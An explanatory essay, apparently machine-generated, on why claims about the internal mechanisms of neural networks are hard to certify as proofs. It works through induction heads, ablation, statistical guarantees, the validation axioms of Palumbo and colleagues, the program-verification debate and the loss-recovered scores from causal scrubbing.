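# Why claims about how neural networks work resist proof-style certification

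## What does a mechanism claim say, and what would certify it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in terms of what its internal parts compute. It typically produces mechanism claims, which state that certain parts of a network produce a certain behavior by carrying out certain steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers as shifting their attention from what they can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. That support matters in practice to an auditor who must decide whether a hidden mechanism lies behind a model's good conduct. The auditor would like evidence as firm as a mathematical proof, but mechanism claims seldom come with a proof.

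### Networks, circuits and ablations

A neural network is a long numerical formula. Its constants, called weights, start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its loss on a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The formula runs in stages called layers, and the numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

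*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the view behind most of this research, which is that a network's weights implement a learned algorithm and different parts of the network carry out different steps. On this view, reverse engineering the network means breaking it into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

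The induction head is a small, concrete case. Most language models are transformers, which are built around components called attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones, and copies a transformed mixture of their activations into the current position. An induction head attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that this token will come next. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the head promotes "B". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where the surname splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "D", an induction head should attend to the first "urs".

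The induction head cannot do this alone. At first, the activations at the second "D" and the first "urs" share nothing that would link the two positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the task therefore takes two layers. At each position, a head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies it in, so the first "urs" now carries a tag meaning "preceded by D". The induction head in the later layer matches the second "D" against that tag and copies out "urs".

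In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behavior and left out this two-step story, because analyzing the weights becomes much more complicated in large models. A head qualifies if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. Calling a head an induction head therefore describes what it does on repeated random sequences, and saying that it works by reading a tag written by an earlier head is a further claim. They also argued that such heads might account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than early ones. They graded their evidence for this as strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but medium and correlational for large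 models.

The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a behavior. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its activity with something uninformative and see how the behavior changes. They can set the activity to zero (zero ablation), to its average over the test data (mean ablation), or to its value on another, randomly chosen input (resampling ablation). *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research for testing interpretability hypotheses, argues for resampling ablation. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activity carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that the network would run just as well with the component deleted, and zero ablation tests something closer to deletion.

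Ablation can also test both whether a circuit is necessary for a behavior and whether it is sufficient. Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small models and found that the models became much worse at using context, which is evidence that the heads are necessary. If the behavior survives when everything except the circuit is ablated, that is evidence that the circuit is sufficient.

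### Four statements about one induction head

Let D be a set of inputs with their frequencies, such as passages of web text that contain some pair "A B" and end in a second "A". A researcher who has found an induction head might make any of the following claims about the model.

- The performance statement: on D, the model predicts the right next token with accuracy at least b.
- The circuit statement: on D, the two heads reproduce that performance when a specified ablation removes everything else.
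- The mechanism claim: the two heads do so because the first writes the identity of the previous token into each position and the second looks up a match and copies what it finds.
- The universal statement: the same holds on all inputs, and not only on D.

Running the model on inputs from D is enough evidence for the performance statement, but it supplies very little evidence about circuits because it doesn't require looking inside the network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so a test set could not have distinguished them. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carries the answer, meaning that transplanting those units' activations from a second input makes the network give its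 answer for the second input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

The circuit statement thus needs interventions, and the choice of intervention is part of the statement. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, illustrates this with experiments that swap each internal coordinate between two inputs with probability p. An explanation that holds up under the mild disturbance at p = 0.1 may fail under the much more severe one at p = 0.5.

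A circuit is still only a list of parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the responsible subset of a network from identifying the algorithm that subset carries out. If D consisted of random sequences of 25 tokens, each repeated once, a head that always attends 24 positions back would copy the correct token every time without any matching. An ablation study that checked only the final predictions would score it exactly like an induction head. For a less artificial case, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of heads in the language model Llama-2-7b that both take part in copying but by different steps: some attend to the next token to be copied, and others attend to the end of the next whole word.

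Evidence for the steps has to come from the intermediate quantities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features (properties of the input that a network represents) into six levels, each with its own evidence. At the lowest level, a decoder can read the feature from the activations better than a predictor without access to them. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. For the induction head, a decoder that recovers "preceded by D" from the activations at "urs" would meet the lowest standard. If overwriting that tag with "preceded by M" made the later head respond to "M" instead, that would be stronger evidence. Redwood Research concede that causal scrubbing tests whether inputs that are interchangeable under the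 hypothesis are also interchangeable to the network, which is weaker than the full mechanism claim.

No number of samples from D can establish the universal statement, because a single exception outside the sample would refute it. Establishing it requires either checking every input or an argument from the weights that covers all inputs at once. Checking every input is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 texts of twenty tokens. The range of inputs a claim covers is also independent of how detailed its account of the mechanism is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that circuit and model agree across a continuous region of inputs. This proves the circuit statement for every input in the region, without any claim about what the parts compute.

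### Proofs and defeasible arguments

If the premises of a deductive argument are true and its steps are valid, the conclusion is true, and no additional premise can change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a defeasible argument as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Its premises support the conclusion but could be true even if the conclusion is false, and further information can remove that support. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of such information, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in the case at hand.

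New evidence can rebut a claim about an induction head or undermine the argument for it. Suppose a researcher zeroes a head, sees copying collapse, and concludes that the head does the copying. If a colleague resamples the same head and copying survives, that result rebuts the conclusion. If the colleague instead finds that zeroing the head pushed activations in later layers outside their normal range, the conclusion may still be right, but the collapse is no longer good evidence for it.

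Redwood Research classed interpretability explanations as defeasible. Someone who has a proof of a proposition, they wrote, will never meet a better proof of its negation, but in interpretability they expected to have to accept arguments that later ones might overturn. This view owes much to the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations. The failure they had in mind involves a model that uses a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs, and has other parts that suppress the rule where it would mislead. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. An explanation that leaves them out can therefore seem to account for all of the model's performance until someone points them out, even though every measurement behind it was correct. Redwood Research did not consider this a flaw unique to their method.

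A machine can also check a proof. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports theorems about how many attention heads a one-layer model needs to represent certain Boolean functions. The theorems and proofs are in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Lean's kernel, its small trusted core, checks each proof, and a human expert checks that the formal statement means the same thing as the English sentence people quote. The expert could be wrong, so even a machine-checked theorem about a network depends on one step that is open to correction.

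### Three kinds of certificate

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that a reader can check without trusting whoever produced it. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, in *Certifying Algorithms*, call an algorithm certifying if it produces, with each output, an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that output. For example, a program that reports that 8,633 is composite can also print the factors 89 and 97, which anyone can multiply to check the result. For neural networks, a certificate is evidence that a second party can check by a fixed procedure and that guarantees a precisely stated claim. These guarantees vary widely in strength.

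The strongest is a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove theorems of the form

E[f(y, M(x))] ≥ b,

where M is the model, f scores its output on input x against the correct answer y, and E takes the average over D. Each proof combines a general argument, that a certain computation on the weights never returns more than the true score of any model of this type, with a record of running the computation on the model in question. Their small transformers pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. One valid proof simply runs the model on all of them, and the bound it yields is the exact accuracy. This certifies the performance statement completely and contains no mechanism at all.

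Where inputs are too many to enumerate, a certificate can be statistical. He and colleagues define one as a rule that wrongly asserts a claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism. Open weights do not remove the need for it, they note, since even a fully observed model has more prompts than anyone can run. Asiaee's version begins by declaring a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. After n independent runs, with n fixed in advance, the measured average lies within

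√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 runs, and a margin of one point about 18,400. An experimenter who looks at the results every hundred runs and stops when they please loses this guarantee, for which reason Asiaee also supplies wider intervals that stay valid under constant monitoring. In either form the guarantee concerns an average over the declared distributions. It leaves room for rare inputs on which the explanation fails badly.

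Most published mechanism claims rest on less than that. Asiaee describes the usual workflow as sampling a few thousand prompts and interventions and reporting a single number. A second party can rerun the measurement and confirm the number, so a reported score certifies that this circuit got this result on these inputs, but it guarantees nothing more. Asiaee and colleagues estimated how often false claims pass when a researcher tests many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and announces success if any of them clears a threshold. With 100 prompts, this procedure endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time.

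A certificate covers only the claim written into it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers provable guarantees that the circuit a search returns will stay the same if someone edits the dataset within a fixed bound. That protects against one real source of unreliability, but it doesn't show that the circuit works the way its discoverer describes. Accuracy on D and agreement between a circuit and a model under a named ablation are both easy to define precisely. It is much harder to define the claim that a model works by computing these features in these steps. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, although a causal definition was proposed in 2025.

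## Why is a claim about a fully known network not a theorem?

A network's weights describe it completely. Its inputs are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, and a computer can calculate the output for any one of them. Every fact about the network's behavior therefore follows from the weights by arithmetic, so it's hard to see why a claim about its mechanism should need samples, confidence levels or defeasible arguments.

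### The enumeration argument

The objection is easiest to state for a claim about a circuit. Let M(x) be the probability that a model gives to the correct next token on input x. Let C(x) be the same probability after mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. For a finite set of inputs X and a tolerance τ, the claim is

|C(x) − M(x)| ≤ τ for every x in X.

For each x this is a calculation that comes out true or false. Running all of them and finding no exception proves the claim by cases, while a single exception refutes it. No unchecked case remains that could overturn the result. Claims about averages can be settled the same way. If D gives each of finitely many inputs a stated frequency, an average over D is a finite sum, and resampling ablation only adds a second finite sum over the inputs that can supply replacement activations. Gross and colleagues proved the accuracy of their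 small transformer this way. On this argument, a claim about a circuit is like the claim that some 300-digit number is prime, in that it is already true or false whether or not anyone has done the calculation.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) classes interpretability as a natural science, though one whose objects are artificial and formal. Natural sciences such as biology test hypotheses about physical phenomena, while formal sciences such as algebra derive theorems from axioms. The paper accepts that a neural network is a deterministic function, which makes it look like an object for a formal science. Researchers can also observe it exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene on it at any point. A physicist in the same position would know every fundamental particle and force and could move each atom at will.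 But while physicists use mathematics to describe what they observe, interpretability researchers use experiments to understand a mathematical object they already have in full.

One proposed reason is that interpretability researchers mostly don't want theorems; they want to know why a network generalizes the way it does. But a claim can be a theorem even if nobody cares to prove it. A stronger proposed reason concerns features, the variables that matter in a network's computation. These are generally neither neurons nor weights, and researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. A file of weights has no entry labeled "subject of the sentence", so a claim that mentions the subject isn't yet a statement about the weights.

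Three obstacles therefore make it hard to prove claims that are provable in principle. Claims about mechanisms are stated in informal language that no calculation can check, there are too many inputs to run, and D is only a proxy for the inputs people care about.

### From a sentence to a checkable statement

Suppose a researcher reports that "this head tracks the subject". In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is "keys". The researcher might mean that the head attends to "keys", that a decoder can recover "keys" from the head's output, or that replacing that output with the head's output from a sentence about a single key would make the model assign "is" a higher probability than "are". A head could pass one of these tests and fail the others. To make any of the tests exact, the researcher must also decide what counts as the subject of a fragment and how often a head can fail and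 still count as tracking it.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, describe what an analyst must supply before anyone can check a claim about how a network works. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that tracks coarse properties of a program's values, such as whether a number is positive, instead of the exact values. The analyst cuts the network t into pieces and writes the explanation as a readable program h with one step for each piece. For each step i, the analyst also supplies an abstraction function αᵢ, which translates the network's activations after piece i into a state of the program, and a concretization function γᵢ, which translates a state of the program back into activations.

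t[1..i] denotes the first i pieces of the network, t[i] denotes piece i alone, and t[i+1..] denotes everything after it. The same notation applies to h. An interpretation is valid with tolerance ε if the following four axioms hold at every i, for inputs x drawn from D.

- Prefix equivalence: after i steps from the start, the network's translated activations equal the program's state. Pr[ αᵢ(t[1..i](x)) = h[1..i](α₀(x)) ] ≥ 1 − ε.
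- Component equivalence: step i of the program, applied to the network's own translated activations, gives the state that the network reaches. Pr[ αᵢ(t[1..i](x)) = h[i](αᵢ₋₁(t[1..i−1](x))) ] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program does the first i steps and the network finishes the job, the output doesn't change. Pr[ t(x) = t[i+1..](γᵢ(h[1..i](α₀(x)))) ] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Component replaceability: if the program does only step i and the network does the rest, the output doesn't change. Pr[ t(x) = t[i+1..](γᵢ(h[i](αᵢ₋₁(t[1..i−1](x))))) ] ≥ 1 − ε.

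The axioms thus interleave the two computations. In a replaceability test, for example, the program parses the input, γ writes the result into the network as activations, and the network continues from there as if it had parsed the input itself.

The tolerance ε is the share of inputs on which an equality may fail. Palumbo and colleagues consider it much too strict in practice to require agreement on every input, but they set no maximum ε. An analyst reports the ε that an interpretation achieves, and readers decide whether it's good enough. Palumbo and colleagues also describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they leave people to judge whether the program is readable.

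Some of the imprecision remains in the choice of translations. If α may be any function, an analyst can hide part of the computation in it. For example, a network that stores 1/x would pass as one that stores x, because α could take the reciprocal. Palumbo and colleagues point out that allowing only linear translations prevents this.

Published claims are often too vague for such a test. For example, a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads in the circuit send a signal that suppresses the repeated name, "John". Palumbo and colleagues sketched how their axioms would apply to this circuit but did not fully evaluate it, because its discoverers had not specified what the signal represents (the name itself, its position, or both) or how the model combines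 the outputs of heads that do the same job.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

Their main test case was a small transformer that they trained to solve 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses of the form "A or B", where A and B are variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The network reached 99.76% accuracy on held-out formulas.

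The program they extracted has three steps. The first part of the network parses the string into a list of clauses. Then 34 neurons (units that each output one number) test the formula against particular assignments. The last layers answer "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active enough. They tried two accounts of the middle step. In the simpler one, each neuron switches on if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, in which a satisfying assignment can also switch a neuron off.

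The table gives ε for each step, as an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Step of the program | Step alone gives the network's state | Output survives replacing the network up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Parse into clauses | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 |
| Test assignments (decision trees) | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Test assignments (short lists) | 0.309 | 0.00290 |
| Answer if any neuron is active | 0.00433 | 0.0128 (trees) or 0.00290 (lists) |

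These are all measurements on a sample. The tiny figure for parsing means the program matched the network on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas. When n random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is about 0.0000375.

Each figure also depends on choices about what to compare. The parsing step matches perfectly only if "a or b" and "b or a" count as the same clause. If order matters, ε rises to 0.849. Ignoring order is reasonable because it doesn't affect the logic, but it is still the analyst's choice. The choice of activation values is harder to justify. The translation into the program's terms counts a neuron as on above an activation of 0.5, but the translation back gives an "on" neuron an activation of 2. Without that boost, replacing the network's first two steps changed the answer on up to 24.9% of formulas with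 the decision trees and 13.5% with the short lists. In the real network, several moderately active neurons can together produce an answer, and a program that represents each neuron only as on or off misses this effect.

Of the two accounts of the middle step, the short lists are worse at predicting which neurons are active but better at predicting the final answer, and a short proof explains why. Between them, the lists that Palumbo and colleagues printed contain all 32 assignments, and a neuron switches on only when an assignment on its list satisfies the formula. So the program answers "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and it can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong. The network erred on 0.24% of held-out formulas, and the program's ε of 0.00290 is about what those errors would produce. Any correct 2-SAT solver, however it worked, would have scored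 the same on final answers. Only the comparison of internal states connects this particular program to this network, and the program failed that comparison on up to 31% of formulas.

The decision trees have the opposite fault. They describe the neurons better, but in the printed version two of the 32 assignments never switch a neuron on, so the program gives the wrong answer on any formula whose only satisfying assignment is one of those two. Both correctness results are proofs about the explanation. They don't establish that the network works the way the explanation describes.

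Palumbo and colleagues derived one result about the network itself that covers every formula. The score that determines how much one position attends to another splits into four terms, which depend only on the two tokens and their positions. They calculated the least attention a clause could receive by combining the lowest possible scores for its tokens with the highest possible scores for everything else. In every formula, the position that holds a clause's second half puts most of its attention on its own clause. The first clause is an exception, but there the rest of the attention goes to an opening parenthesis, which contains no information. The bound needed only a small table of terms, while running all the formulas, of which there are up to 10^20, would take about three million years at a million per second.

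It proves something weaker than the parsing claim, though. Attending to the right tokens makes parsing possible, but parsing also depends on what the network does with those tokens afterwards, and the evidence for that is the 80,000 matches.

Under the axioms, errors can also add up along a chain of steps. If each step alone fails on a share ε of inputs, the first i steps together may fail on as much as iε, so a chain of a hundred steps that each fail on 1% of inputs has no guarantee. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues corrupted 1% of the clauses that the parsing step produced, which spoiled nearly one formula in ten. The results of testing later steps in isolation didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own activations. With the decision trees, the failure limit for the whole program rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

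In a second case, Palumbo and colleagues examined a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, which Nanda and colleagues had earlier explained in terms of sines and cosines. The axioms held with an ε of 0.000335, again with no mismatch in the sample. There are only 113², or 12,769, possible inputs, so checking the rest would have replaced this statistical limit with an exact count. But the perfect match depended on a generous definition of "equal" for the middle step, which counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. Comparing the numbers rounded to one decimal place instead gave an ε of 1, the worst possible value. Checking every input would therefore have proved the claim under the first definition but refuted it under the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen precision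 and a chosen way of measuring it, and that the right choice depends on what the interpreter wants to do.

### Too many inputs, and mostly the wrong ones

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them at once, so there are 50,257^1,024 possible full-length inputs, or roughly 10^4814. A machine that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 10^35 by now.

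Mathematicians sometimes accept statistical evidence for a mathematical fact when the full calculation is out of reach. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) mentions Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which determines, with a very small probability of error, whether a huge number is prime. Each run makes a short calculation with a randomly chosen smaller number, and if the number under test is composite, at least half of the possible choices reveal it. A composite number therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty runs. Random testing gives no similar guarantee for a universal claim about a circuit, because the claim may fail on only one of 10^4814 sequences.

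A proof that reasons from the weights can avoid checking every input, as the attention bound did for 2-SAT. But for a language model, people might not want a theorem about every input, because nearly all of those 10^4814 sequences are gibberish. A head that reliably tracks the subject of English sentences may do something else on random strings. The universal statement would then be false, even though the useful claim about English sentences was true.

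So the claim has to specify D, the set of inputs it covers, and this creates another problem. Suppose someone lists 10,000 English sentences, runs the model on all of them and finds that the circuit agrees with it within the tolerance every time. That result is a theorem, but only about those 10,000 sentences. The auditor wants to know about the prompts that people will send next year, and neither the weights nor anything else available today defines that set. No proof about the network can show that the list resembles those prompts, because that depends on what people choose to send.

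### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists had a similar argument about ordinary software. In the 1960s, some of them began trying to prove programs correct. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, claimed that one can, in principle, deduce everything a program will do from its text alone. The enumeration argument relies on a newer form of this premise.

De Millo and colleagues replied that even in mathematics, a proof alone doesn't make people trust a theorem. In their view, mathematicians come to trust it because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalize it and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture was accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in either. Nobody gives the long, tedious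 proof that a program is correct this kind of attention, so De Millo and colleagues expected such proofs to convince no one. The note accompanying *Letter to the Editor*, one of the replies to them, calls their observations excellent but objects that they compared sensible engineering without verification to a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

Proof checkers such as Lean have since weakened this argument, because checking a proof no longer takes human readers. Part of it still applies to claims about mechanisms, because people ask for a mechanism in order to understand the network. A table of a billion verified cases could make a claim about a circuit certain but leave readers with no idea how the circuit works.

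In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification*. He argued that algorithms are logical structures, so deduction can establish facts about them. But a program running on a machine is a physical cause of physical events, and deduction alone cannot establish what a physical object will do. He concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

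A year later, the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the furious response in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He reports that the critics Bevier, Smith and Young answered that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that verification, like any physical science, aims at accurate predictions, in this case about running programs. Dobson and Randell held that a correctness proof rules out certain kinds of error and so gives evidence that a program will run properly. Barwise thought that both sides were dealing with an old puzzle about applied mathematics. A theorem is always about a mathematical model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model fits. He called confusing the model with the world the Fallacy of Identification. He considered engineers' models of computers better than most models because engineers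 understand computers well.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short counterexample to the claim that verification is always impossible. If the specification is a statement that is true no matter what, a single step of logic proves that the physical program meets it. But this proof doesn't rule out anything the program might do.

Fetzer's objection applies only partly to neural networks. The readable program h and the network's formula t are both mathematical objects, so whether h matches t on a given set of inputs is a mathematical question. The difficulty in making a mechanism claim a theorem therefore doesn't come from science being empirical.

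The physical gap exists for networks too, but it is usually small. Computers round their numbers, and parallel processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same model can give slightly different probabilities on two machines. An analyst can allow for rounding in the theorem. The gap between a model and the product built around it is wider. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that mechanistic explanations cover only the network, while people deal with systems that may also search, call tools or combine several models.

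The biggest difference from ordinary software is the specification. The author of a sorting program can state the right output for every possible list, so a proof can cover all lists without assuming anything about which ones users will sort. Nobody can write such a specification for "tracks the subject" in open-ended text, so the claim has to depend on D instead.

Paulson (2025) notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people who verify a security system typically assume its encryption is unbreakable, and that someone has to address each such assumption, though not necessarily with a proof. An auditor who relies on a theorem about a circuit in a language model would have at least three assumptions to address. The company must be running the same weights that the analyst studied, which the auditor can check by comparing files. The hardware must compute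 the formula closely enough, which engineers can test. The users' prompts must resemble D, which the auditor has to keep checking for as long as people use the model.

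## What does "explains X% of the behavior" measure?

Palumbo and colleagues score an interpretation by its failure rate. For most mechanism claims, researchers instead ablate everything the explanation leaves out, measure how well the network still performs, and report the result as a percentage. This percentage is a position on a scale between two measured performances, so "this circuit explains 87% of the behavior" does not mean that 13% of the mechanism is missing. The researcher chooses where the scale starts, how to ablate, and which aspect of the output to measure.

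### Causal scrubbing step by step

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing so that the hypothesis itself would determine which activations to replace. The researcher supplies three things:

- G, the network drawn as a graph, in which each node is a computation and arrows show which results feed into which.
- I, the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can follow.
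- c, a correspondence that matches each node of I with a node of G.

The correspondence is only a list of pairs, without the translation functions that Palumbo and colleagues require. A researcher can therefore claim that a head represents "the first parenthesis is open" without knowing how the head encodes that in numbers.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, illustrate the method with a network that takes three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D combines the two answers with "or". Under the hypothesis, node C and the third number do not matter.

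If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of swap should leave the behavior intact. The first replaces a node's activation with its activation on an equivalent input. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The second replaces anything the hypothesis treats as unimportant with its value on any input. C's activation can come from any input, and so can whatever A receives from the second and third numbers.

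Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. It starts at the output and works back towards the inputs. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, a run might go like this:

1. For D, draw a random input that gives the same answer to "is either of the first two numbers greater than 3?", such as (2, 9, 1).
2. For A, draw an input that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on whether the first number is greater than 3. It isn't, so (1, 7, 8) will do.
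3. For B, draw an input that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on the second number, such as (0, 4, 2).
4. For C, draw any input.
5. Compute A from the first number of (1, 7, 8) and B from the second number of (0, 4, 2), with random values for everything else they receive. Compute D from the results and from C, and score the output against the label of (5, 6, 7).

D receives activations from several inputs that share only the properties named in the hypothesis, and the network never runs on the reference input. Averaging the loss over many reference inputs gives the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is accurate, the swaps destroy only irrelevant information, so the scrubbed loss should be close to the original loss.

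Such a test involves many decisions. In step 5, if a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes them all from the same random example. Drawing each one separately would make the result depend on how finely the researcher divided the graph, since an attention layer can be a single node or one node per head.

### Loss recovered and the results of 2022

To turn the scrubbed loss into a percentage, Redwood Research placed it between two reference points:

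loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the undamaged network. L_baseline is the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs, which represents the hypothesis that nothing in the network matters. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing doesn't raise the loss and 0% if scrubbing raises it as much as shuffling does.

The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. It is negative if the swaps make the network confidently wrong more often than shuffling does. It can exceed 100% if the explanation leaves out parts that hurt performance on D, because scrubbing those parts can bring the loss below the original. Redwood Research described the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses that is not very meaningful as a fraction.

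The main test case was a three-layer transformer that reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are balanced. It classified 99.99% of random sequences correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling raised the loss to 4.30.

A string of parentheses is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, counting from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Chan and colleagues hypothesized that three attention heads determine whether a model classifies a string as balanced. Two check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and the third checks the nesting. This hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss. Adding a claim about where the two counting heads get their information lowered the score to 88%. Adding instead a claim about how the nesting head combines information from each position lowered it to 84%.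 Adding both claims lowered it to 72%.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also tests the two-step account of induction heads, in which an earlier head writes the tag that the induction head matches. It splits this account into three claims and tests each separately in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads. The claim that what the induction head copies depends only on the token at the copied position recovered 90%. The claim that the tag comes only from the previous-token head recovered 79%. The claim that the current token alone determines what the induction head looks for recovered 51%. Applying all three claims at once recovered 35%.

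They then loosened the hypothesis in stages. Allowing every head in the earlier layer to contribute through its average attention brought the score to 62%. Allowing matches on the last three tokens instead of one brought it to 76%, which makes sense if an induction head responds more strongly when two tokens in a row match. Some heads in the earlier layer attend to previous copies of the current token. Leaving those heads and the previous-token head undisturbed raised the score to 91%, but left the hypothesis with few claims about what these heads do. The team preferred a version that scored 86%, which treats the heads that attend to previous copies as if they always attended to the current token.

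These percentages are on a different scale from those for the parenthesis checker, which ran from a shuffled output at 0% to a nearly perfect classifier at 100%. Here, 100% is the intact language model and 0% is the same model with only its two induction heads resampled. Resampling them raised the loss on selected passages of web text from 0.160 to 0.213, so the full scale covers a gap of 0.053. The simple account scored 35% and left an error of only about 0.034 in the loss, while the parenthesis hypothesis that scored 93% left an error of 0.30.

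### Why more detailed claims score lower

A hypothesis that explains nothing is guaranteed a score of 100%. Chan and colleagues include the hypothesis that the network as a whole computes whether the string is balanced. It only permits replacing the network's output on one string with its output on another when both are balanced or both are unbalanced, which leaves the average loss unchanged.

Each additional claim lets the test swap more activations. If a researcher claims only that a head checks the nesting, the test replaces the head's output with its output on another string that gives the same result on that check. If the researcher also claims that the head reads a separate pass-or-fail result at each position, the test can take each position's activations from a different string. The test of the most detailed parenthesis hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 strings in a single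 run.

Small inaccuracies then add up. The nesting head outputs "unbalanced" if any position fails, so one faulty activation can make it misclassify a balanced string. Suppose each of 40 swapped positions had an independent 2% chance of wrongly registering as a failure. The head would misclassify 55% of balanced strings, although the account of each position was 98% accurate. Something like this seems to have happened with the position-by-position claim, which scored 77% in its initial form. Nearly all the drop in performance was on balanced strings, where the average loss was 3.61.

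The team raised that score to 84% by correcting their assumption that a head in the bottom layer spreads its attention evenly over all later positions. The head also attends slightly to earlier ones. The corrected account uses a weighted proportion of opening parentheses instead of the plain one. Both versions classify every string correctly, so no test of the outputs could have shown which was closer to what the network does.

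A better explanation can therefore get a lower score. The hypothesis that scored 72% includes everything in the one that scored 93%, plus an account of how the heads get their information. Its loss of 1.22 is close to the sum of the losses of the two partial refinements, 0.55 and 0.68. Redwood Research said they prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but they did not define specificity, so there is no measure of how much a hypothesis claims to report alongside the percentage. Added detail doesn't always lower the score, either. Detail about the inputs to the nesting head once raised it from 77% to 84%, for reasons the team thought unjustified.

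### Compared with what?

A score of 72% sounds as though it must beat knowing nothing. In the parenthesis task, it doesn't. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so someone who never looked at them could assign a 26% probability of "balanced" to every string. The average loss would be

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573,

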